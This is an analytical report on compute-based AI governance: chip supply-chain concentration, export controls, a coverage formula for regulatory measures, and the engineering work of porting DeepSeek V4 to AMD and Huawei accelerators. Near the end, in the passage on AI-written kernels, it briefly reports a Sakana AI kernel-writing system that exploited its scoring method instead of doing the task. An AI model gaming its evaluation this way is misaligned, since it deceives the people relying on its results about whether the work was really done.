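# Hardware diversity and portable software as a challenge to compute-based AI governance

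## AI chips as a point of control

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Governments do this by monitoring, subsidising, rationing or withholding compute. The United States has gone furthest, restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) is the founding statement of the approach. Part of its case was that very few companies make AI chips, and that one American company, Nvidia, designed almost all of those in data centres. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei now ship such chips in volume too, and software increasingly lets developers move a model from one company's chips to another's. It is an open question how much of the strategy still works under these conditions.

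### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. The individual multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes much sooner than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for computer graphics. Google's are called TPUs, Amazon's main line is Trainium, and Huawei's is Ascend.

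These chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. The research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the method divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on peak specifications, and a chip with slow memory or poor software can perform well below them.

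AI models go through three stages with different hardware needs. In pre-training, the model learns from large amounts of data, such as text from the internet. This is the largest single computing job, and for an advanced model it requires thousands of accelerators connected by a fast network. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks and trains it to behave acceptably. As of 2024, this typically took much less compute than pre-training, according to Sastry and colleagues. In the last stage, inference, the finished model responds to users. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but popular services run so many copies that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. A country without enough chips to pre-train a frontier model may therefore still have enough to run models trained by others.

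### The supply chain from lithography to the model

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain run by so few firms that whoever controls those firms also controls every later stage. Several stages of the AI chip supply chain may qualify.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, one layer at a time. Shorter wavelengths print finer features, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to its *Strategic report*, the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most of the layers in microchips.

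Foundries buy these machines and manufacture the chips that other companies design. According to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, Taiwan's TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, while SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, had 5%. Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including those used in cars and phones.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), three companies share the entire HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

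Chip designers develop both the accelerator and the software used to program it. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at 65.5% of the computing capacity that the five largest designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, with Google second at a little over a fifth.

Server makers mount the accelerators in racks with processors, networking and cooling. This is the least concentrated stage. Dell, the largest brand, had 13.4% of worldwide server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of the market researcher IDC. Fewer companies make servers built for AI, and Taiwan's Foxconn has roughly 40% of that market, according to TVBS News.

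Cloud companies fill data centres with these servers and rent them out. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in that quarter. The developers who train and run models are at the end of the chain, and Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier. The distinction between developers and cloud companies has since become less clear. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, both entered the top ten cloud infrastructure providers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

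Chip manufacturing and the ownership of AI compute have both become more concentrated. TSMC held 66% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The earlier picture of a concentrated supply chain looks least accurate for chip design. The change there is hard to measure, however, because the 2024 figure for Nvidia's share, over 90%, covered only data-centre GPUs and so excluded Google's TPUs.

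### Four properties that make compute governable

AI has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, which is not true of a chip. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Sastry and colleagues derive from these differences four properties that make compute the easiest of the three to govern.

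Large compute clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cost billions of dollars and need permits and power connections. A government can therefore learn who could train a frontier model, from paperwork in its own territory and partly from satellite images abroad. Organizations outside government can also estimate how much compute exists. Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). But an owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show what the machines inside are computing.

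Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A government can therefore decide who gets compute and cut off actors who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues contrast compute with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Once an algorithm has been published, a government can no longer control who uses it.

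Compute can be measured, so rules can set numerical thresholds for it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, and they can estimate how many operations were used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve, because developers can then train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

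The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain. It leaves a government with few companies to regulate and makes the other three properties easier to use. For example, a register of chips is easier to keep when one firm sells nearly all of them. Sastry and colleagues conceded that the facts behind this property "could change over time". They also listed decoupling among the risks of compute-based governance, because a country cut off from foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own.

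Detectability, excludability and quantifiability come from physics and the nature of hardware, so they hold for Huawei's Ascend chips as much as for Nvidia's. A Huawei cluster also draws megawatts of power and takes up floor space. The fourth property, concentration, depends on the market and can change over time. New vendors directly reduce concentration but have little effect on the other three properties, with a partial exception for excludability. A chip's holder can always shut others out, but that helps a government only if the holder, or the company that sold the chip, answers to that government.

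### Five levers

Governments have built or proposed five main tools that rely on control over AI chips. Export rules require sellers to obtain a licence before shipping chips above a set performance level to certain countries. According to the law firm Steptoe, the US introduced its rules in October 2022 and expanded them several times before May 2025, when the Trump administration revoked a Biden-era framework that would have capped chip sales to most US trading partners.

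Location verification means checking, by technical or physical means, that a chip is where its owner says it is. It is aimed at diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user without a licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to carry out these checks.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a chip that report or limit how its owner uses it. For example, Sastry and colleagues explore a physical limit on the networking between chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

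Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud companies to identify their customers and to report or refuse some of them. They address a gap in export rules, under which a developer who cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country.

Controls on chipmaking inputs deny factories the machines, parts or memory they need to make accelerators. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would extend these controls to advanced DUV machines and to the servicing of equipment already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

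### Two hypotheses about a many-vendor world

Most AI software was developed on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which does not run on other companies' accelerators. To use another company's chip, a developer has to port the model, which means adapting it and the software around it. A developer who has done this can use a multi-vendor stack, which combines compute from several chip designers with software that runs on more than one designer's chips.

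The effect of hardware diversity and portable software on the five levers is disputed. Under the erosion hypothesis, each new vendor and each fall in the cost of porting software weakens the levers, because a developer whom one vendor must refuse can turn to another. Under the coverage hypothesis, the levers stay as strong as before if the government applies them to every vendor, but enforcement costs more because there are more firms to license, inspect and audit.

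If a government denies a developer Nvidia's chips, the coverage hypothesis implies that AMD, Google and Amazon will refuse the developer too, while the erosion hypothesis implies that it will find a seller the rule does not bind. In the second case, the developer bears only the cost of porting its software and any loss in chip quality. The disagreement therefore depends on how much usable compute a given rule leaves uncovered and how much it costs to switch to that compute, both of which can be measured at least roughly. The answer may differ between types of control. A performance limit applies to any chip with a specification sheet, whoever designed it, but a location check that relies on a chip's own circuitry requires each designer to build it in, and a designer outside the government's reach can decline.

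The erosion hypothesis is easy to confuse with a more general scepticism about chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms let developers get more from less compute, and success increasingly depends on spreading AI through the economy. These are serious objections, and they bear on how much compute controls can achieve. But they would hold even if Nvidia made every accelerator, so they have little bearing on whether having more vendors weakens the controls further.

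People also tend to conflate two developments that are both called hardware diversity. One is the arrival of more chip designers within reach of US and allied law. The main example is Google, which held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes that lead to the TPUs Google designs. Google's chips give Nvidia competition, but for a US regulator they mean dealing with one more American company.

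The other development is a supply of Chinese chips, led by Huawei, that US law does not reach. So far it is small compared with the first. In Voronoi's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 132,000 of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 3%, and American companies designed the rest. The count covers only five designers, so it misses smaller Chinese ones, and the underlying estimates are rough. Even if the Chinese figure doubled, most of the recent diversification would still fall under American jurisdiction, where the coverage hypothesis is most plausible. For a Chinese developer, however, the total matters less than whether the domestic supply is enough for its next model.

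A team that has rewritten its code to run on both Nvidia's and Google's chips already depends much less on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. It could probably move to Huawei's Ascend chips more easily than a team that never left Nvidia. Diversification that looks harmless to US policymakers could therefore make it easier to leave American hardware altogether.

The reach of "US and allied law" can also change. Several of the tightest chokepoints are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and US control over them depends partly on those governments' consent. In November 2026 the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China is also trying to make its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had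 begun producing DUV machines, though not yet on a scale that threatens ASML's business.

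## How many firms stand between a regulator and AI compute

A regulator can require a measure on every AI chip, such as a location check, through the companies that design the chips or the companies that own them. Both groups are still small. Nvidia and Google designed 87% of the computing capacity that the five largest designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, and five companies owned about 71% of the world's stock of AI compute. But chips that used to stay with their designer are starting to move to other companies, which makes a list of designers or owners less useful to a regulator.

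### Who designs the chips

According to Voronoi, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents that quarter, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000. Its figure for Huawei, 132,000, is almost exactly one-fourth of the 530,000 that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for all of 2025, so it is probably an annual estimate divided by four. The annual estimate is itself uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips that China made without foreign parts.

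Nvidia's lead is larger in computing capacity than in number of chips. By late 2025 it had sold about half of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, but these made up over 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An inspector who tracked only Nvidia's chips would therefore miss about half of all AI chips but only about a third of the computing capacity.

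Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Google's shipments also only roughly doubled over the full nine months from the fourth quarter of 2025, and the market has been doubling about every nine months. If the market kept to that trend, Google's share is still a little over a fifth.

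Several smaller designers fall outside the five-company count. China's Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's speed, so together they equal fewer than 30,000 H100s. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably old and slow. Microsoft, Intel and the start-up Cerebras also design accelerators. Epoch AI thinks the designers it does not track together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which adds another designer.

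### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to a summary of Epoch AI's data on longform.social. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, about as much as Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

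That 5% leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. A separate estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, is that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

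Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other developer, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little hardware. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, they used around 6 million, or 30% of the world's stock. Most AI compute therefore serves other purposes, such as ranking advertisements and running other companies' software.

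Chips can be rented more than once before a developer uses them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Microsoft itself rents some chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX, which built its data centres for its own models, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Even with a complete and accurate register of owners, a government would need the rental contracts to know who was using which chips.

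### Chips that travel and chips that stay

Merchant chips are chips that a designer sells to outside buyers, who can install them anywhere and resell them. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are the main examples. Captive chips stay in their designer's data centres, where customers can only rent them. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips began this way. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TPUs and Trainium chips made up 27% of the capacity that the five designers shipped. Huawei does both, selling Ascend chips to Chinese customers and running its own data centres.

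Captive chips make a regulator's job easier because one company knows where all of them are. Epoch AI estimates that about a million of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were at two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi at the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips are more scattered. About half of its data-centre revenue comes from customers outside its top four or five, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership.

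But captive chips are hard for outsiders to count because there are no sales to add up. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, working mostly from satellite images and analysts' reports. After Amazon disclosed the real figure, Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. A regulator who relies on the owners of captive chips needs their cooperation or the power to demand records.

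Google is now turning the TPU into a chip it sells to other companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, told clients in 2025 that Google would sell whole systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. If all of those were TPUv7s, they would provide as much compute as 2.3 million H100s, about twice what Anthropic was using at the end of that year. Anthropic may rent some of them rather than buy them. By July 2026, Google was selling TPUs for use on customers' own premises (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). System sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

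Nearly 100 customers now use TPUs, including Apple and the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, according to 黃's *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金* (2026). That number doesn't separate buyers from renters. Google expects revenue from TPU systems to rise markedly in 2027. Oracle will start putting TPUs in its own cloud that year, making it the first large cloud company other than Google to do so, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌，盘后暴跌* (2026).

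Amazon has done much less to make its chips available outside its own data centres. Trainium2's only large outside user, Anthropic, rents the chips in those data centres, so on the evidence up to early 2026, Trainium is still captive.

Investors add to the number of firms involved. CRN reports that Broadcom has partnered with the finance companies Apollo and Blackstone to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. In deals like this, the AI developer, the investors who pay for the chips and the data centre's operator can all be different firms. Epoch AI notes that outside investors already own part of some data centres that it attributes to a single AI company.

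### More designers, the same suppliers

The number of companies at each layer varies a good deal:

| Layer | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC | 1 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei, Cambricon, Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, OpenAI | at least 11 |
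| Ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 5 with about 71% |
| Frontier development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX | 5 using about 30% |

When OpenAI became a chip designer, it added one firm to the fourth row and none to the first three, which is typical. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC, and a company that wants its own chip usually hires a design partner that does the same. Broadcom has contracts to deliver 1.3 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI in 2027 and expects to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Broadcom's newest platform for custom chips relies on TSMC to stack and package the silicon and has room for up to 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

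Three of the newer designs, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, share a design partner and a manufacturer, TSMC. Google is adding a second design partner, Taiwan's MediaTek, but TSMC will still make its chips. Huawei and Cambricon are exceptions, because US controls have pushed them towards Chinese factories. The section on factories, memory and lithography covers how far shared suppliers limit these two and the other firms.

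### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

For the market before diversification, suppose that Nvidia had 90% and two rivals had 5% each. These numbers are illustrative, because Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. The index is then

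90² + 5² + 5² = 8,150,

which corresponds to 1.2 equal firms. With the measured shares for the fourth quarter of 2025, it is

65.6² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,820,

or 2.1 equal firms. That is a large fall in the index, but the market is still about as concentrated as one with two equal companies. The fall comes from Nvidia's smaller share. If Google is one of the two 5% rivals in the starting example, it gains about two-thirds of the share that Nvidia loses, and the other designers gain the rest.

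If TSMC made every chip in that quarter except Huawei's 2.9%, the same index for manufacturing is about 9,400, the equivalent of 1.1 firms. Adding another American designer that uses TSMC would hardly change it.

The index has a serious limitation for a regulator because it does not reflect which firm has which share. If Google and Huawei swapped shares, the score would still be 4,820, but over a fifth of new compute would come from a company beyond the reach of US law.

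### Measuring the coverage of a rule

Coverage is a better measure for this purpose. For each vendor, take its share of the market and multiply it by the fraction of its chips that carry the measure in question. The sum over all vendors is the share of compute that the measure reaches:

coverage = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Here s is a vendor's share and f is the fraction of its chips that carry the measure. The shares in the last three rows of the table are real figures for the fourth quarter of 2025. The 90% share in the first row and the choice of participating vendors are hypothetical, and every participant fits the measure to all of its chips (f = 1).

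| Who takes part | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia alone, with 90% of the market | 90% |
| Nvidia alone, with its actual 65.6% | 66% |
| Nvidia, Google and Amazon | 92% |
| Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | 97% |

Diversification reduces the regulator's coverage by 24 percentage points if only Nvidia takes part. Adding agreements with Google and Amazon restores all of it. This is the best case for the coverage hypothesis, and it holds partly because both companies have kept most of their chips in their own buildings. Google can report where its TPUs are without redesigning anything, as long as they stay in those buildings.

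Outside sales can therefore reduce coverage. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Google sells a third of its TPUs to other companies and the measure no longer covers those chips. Google's f falls from 1 to two-thirds, and coverage with the three companies drops from 92% to 85%, even though the number of designers hasn't changed. Google could prevent the loss by building the measure into the chips or writing it into its sales contracts, but, like Nvidia, it would then have to keep track of hardware held by others.

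Existing chips also reduce coverage. The table describes new shipments, and a feature built into new chips doesn't affect the 20 million H100-equivalents already installed. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, as they have since 2024, and no old chips retire, new chips will make up 60% of the stock after one year and 84% after two. A measure that covers 92% of new chips would therefore reach only about 55% of all compute after one year, while rules that bind owners can cover installed chips without this delay.

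### When the remainder is enough

Even 92% coverage leaves out about 360,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. A large training run needs many chips working together for months, so these chips might be enough for one if they had a single owner, but they pose little risk if they are spread among hundreds of separate buyers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the site's peak speed. If the chips achieved 40% of that halved speed in practice, the site would perform 3.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second and finish a run of Grok 4's size in about 180 days. The 40% is illustrative, and Huawei's Ascend chips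 may do worse.

Horinger held about 0.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule that covered 99% of this compute could therefore still leave enough for such a run, if one company had gathered it. If Horinger's chips were split equally among a hundred owners who didn't cooperate, each would need about 50 years for the run.

Huawei can gather chips in one place more easily than buyers of smuggled chips, because it can keep the ones it makes while they have to assemble theirs from many purchases. But the median estimate of smuggled compute is larger than Huawei's entire output in 2025, and an eighth of it in one cluster would match Horinger's capacity without any new vendor. In the formula, smuggling can reduce a vendor's f below 1, and on these estimates that loss has mattered about as much for China as Huawei's existence.

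Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year at that rate, by the same calculation, Horinger would need two and a half years for a frontier-sized run. An uncovered supply of compute has to grow just as fast, or its owner has to rely on smaller models and better algorithms. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

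A developer can also gather chips by renting them from several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own part of the total. Customer checks are meant to solve this problem. The argument about gathering chips applies only to training, because inference needs so few chips per copy of a model that the remaining chips are useful for it even if they are widely scattered.

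## Moving a model to another maker's chip

Compute that a rule doesn't cover helps a developer only if the developer's models can run on it. A trained model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a description of how to calculate with them. Neither depends on a particular chip, but the software that performs the calculations does, because engineers write much of it for one company's hardware.

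The top layer of that software is framework code, usually Python written with a library such as PyTorch, that sets out the model's operations in order. Serving engines such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang work at the same level and decide which users' requests the chips process together. Each operation calls a kernel, a small program that carries out, say, a matrix multiplication on the chip. Communication libraries move data between chips, since a large model doesn't fit on one. Compilers and drivers turn all of this into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's package of compilers, kernels and libraries is CUDA, AMD's is ROCm, and Huawei's is CANN. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei began to open-source CANN in August 2025. Developers who port a model to another maker's chip keep most of the top layer and replace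 much of the software below it.

### The steps of a port

In April 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, released V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes moving V4-Flash to AMD's MI250, an older accelerator that the existing AMD version of the software did not support.

The framework layer needed the least work. Huang kept SGLang and the original weights, added the MI250 as a build target, repaired the paths to AMD's libraries and worked around a missing network card. This step can be done in a day. AMD's engineers had V4-Pro running on their newer MI355X on launch day, because they could use PyTorch's generic routines in place of the kernels they hadn't written yet. But Shan and colleagues found that each user got only one or two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which is slower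 than people read.

Kernels take longer because a fast kernel has to fit the chip. Its design depends on how much data the chip's local memory holds, how many threads run in step (64 on the MI250, 32 on Nvidia's chips) and which multiplication instructions exist. Huawei's Ascend 950 differs even more, with separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other operations, each running its own code. Engineers can write a kernel by hand for each chip, or write it once in a language such as Triton or TileLang and let a compiler translate it. DeepSeek used TileLang for most of V4's kernels, which merge what would otherwise have been hundreds of small operations, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Recompiling is quick, but the kernel may run slowly until someone adjusts settings such as the size of the blocks in which the chip processes a matrix.

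Communication between chips matters a great deal for V4 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them (6 of 256 in V4-Flash). The experts sit on different chips, so every layer has to send tokens out and collect the results. DeepSeek's engineers hide this traffic by calculating with one group of experts while the tokens for the next group are still on their way. The method works fully if the calculation takes at least as long as the transfer. In V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert requires 6hd operations and 3h bytes of traffic, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. If C is the chip's operations per second and B is the bytes per second that its links carry, the condition is

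6hd / C ≥ 3h / B, or C / B ≤ 2d = 6,144.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second, and faster links add little. A slower chip needs less bandwidth. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

Chips also differ in the number formats they can multiply. V4-Flash stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, which can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, times a shared scale factor. The MI250 has no instruction for multiplying these 4-bit numbers. Huang's kernels double each value to make it a whole number, multiply the results with the chip's 8-bit integer instructions, and correct the scale afterwards. Huawei's older chips can use a converted copy of the model instead. The setup guide in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4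 Flash* gives instructions for running a copy with 8-bit weights on one machine with eight 64-gigabyte accelerators. The model's 284 billion weights fit, taking up about 284 gigabytes in that form, but need nearly twice as much memory as the original.

Engineers then have to check that the ported model calculates correctly. In an early version of Huang's port, one kernel returned only zeros. After Huang replaced it, the first half of each expert's calculation had a cosine similarity of 0.999996 to a reference (1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional), but the second half scored only about 0.24. The kernel was returning its results in the wrong order, with blocks of 16 rows shuffled inside each group of 128. Huang fixed this by shuffling the weights the opposite way while loading them. The corrected model produced 14 to 20 tokens per second, compared with about 60 for the faulty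 early version.

Tuning accounts for most of the remaining time. Later versions of Huang's port reached about 74 tokens per second on the same number of chips. The largest jump, from 25.5 to 60.2, came when Huang replaced AMD's standard communication routine with one in which each chip reads directly from the others' memory. The port at first took 12.9 seconds to process a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, but later processed one of 4,600 tokens in under 2 seconds.

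AMD's own work on V4-Pro followed a similar course. Its engineers got some output from the model on launch day and had the 4-bit experts working some days later. By day 26 they had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing the generic routines with proper kernels. In early June, about six weeks after launch, V4-Pro still could not run across several AMD machines at once. Throughput per megawatt on Nvidia's B200 rose only about 1.7-fold over the same weeks because its software had worked well from the start. Getting first output from a model on another maker's chip can therefore take a day, but reaching competitive speed takes a month or more of skilled work, and the leading platform keeps improving during that time.

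### Errors and upkeep

A developer who supports several kinds of chip has a set of kernels for each, and a faulty kernel often doesn't crash. Nvidia's serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, contained a kernel that assumed a model width of 4,096. That was correct for V4-Flash, but V4-Pro has a width of 7,168. A built-in check blocked the larger model from running, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check without changing the kernel. For more than a week, the engine produced corrupted output when running V4-Pro with default settings, until Shan and colleagues supplied a fix. This happened on Nvidia hardware, so porting isn't the only source of such errors, but each added platform brings more kernels in which they can occur.

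*Kernel Contracts* (2026) gives examples from other vendors, including Huawei software that changed the precision of a calculation without notice and AMD software that accepted out-of-bounds input. The paper proposes a written specification for every kernel, with a reference result and a permitted error. The test for each specification must also catch a deliberately faulty kernel that passes basic checks, to show that the test works.

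Choosing the permitted error is hard because correct kernels can give different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. When DeepSeek's engineers want to compare a TileLang kernel with a hand-written CUDA one, they have TileLang keep the same order of operations. The outputs should then match to the last bit, and any difference points to a bug. Huang had no such guarantee for the whole model. In one test of sixteen long prompts, the first token changed between rounds for two of them.

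Ports also need maintenance. When Huang's changes were moved to a newer version of SGLang, speed fell from about 74 to 53 tokens per second because the code that selected one of the MI250's special kernels was missing.

AI systems now do part of this work. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for several vendors' chips and for Meta's own chips, which the underlying AI models had learned nothing about in training. Its kernels were correct in all 480 combinations of operation and platform that Meta tested, and it cut development time from weeks to hours. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) applies a similar method to Ascend chips. An AI agent edits a kernel, compiles it, runs it on real hardware and measures the result. The agent cut the running time of a matrix multiplication by 6.55% only by changing how the kernel divides up the work.

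The agent cannot edit the accuracy test, which is a sensible precaution. *Kernel Contracts* discusses a kernel-writing system from Sakana AI that exploited its scoring method instead of doing the task. As kernels become easier to write, testing them will probably make up more of the work of porting a model.

### Frontier models on several makers' chips

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a frontier developer can do without Nvidia's accelerators. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs for Claude. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing showed about $400 billion of compute commitments tied to TPUs, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

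OpenAI is also spreading its work over more chips. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom in nine months, with some help from OpenAI's own models. By October it was deploying the chip in servers with AMD host processors (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*). It also plans to buy TPUs, and in November it contracted for 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X accelerators over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Plans and contracts are weaker evidence than a running service, but OpenAI is unlikely to have signed a six-year contract for AMD capacity if it doubted that its models would run on AMD's chips.

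All of these chips are American, but the ports show that frontier models do not technically require CUDA. The companies involved can afford large engineering teams, and Google designs its chips and models together. Huawei's chips had neither advantage until a leading developer chose to work on them.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

Only Nvidia's software, CUDA, could properly run DeepSeek's earlier models, V3 and R1, on the day they were released. Shan and colleagues count two platforms that could do so for V4, CUDA and Huawei's CANN. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei announced support for V4 on its Ascend 950 chips within hours of the release. DeepSeek itself used Huawei's chips to serve part of its traffic from the first day.

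Other Chinese chips ran V4 too. TrendForce lists launch-day support from Cambricon and notes that support on non-Nvidia chips used to lag by months. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used its FlagOS software to adapt V4-Flash to more than eight chip architectures, including those of Hygon and Moore Threads. Shan and colleagues may count fewer platforms because they expect good speed as well as correct output, and a launch-day announcement does not establish either.

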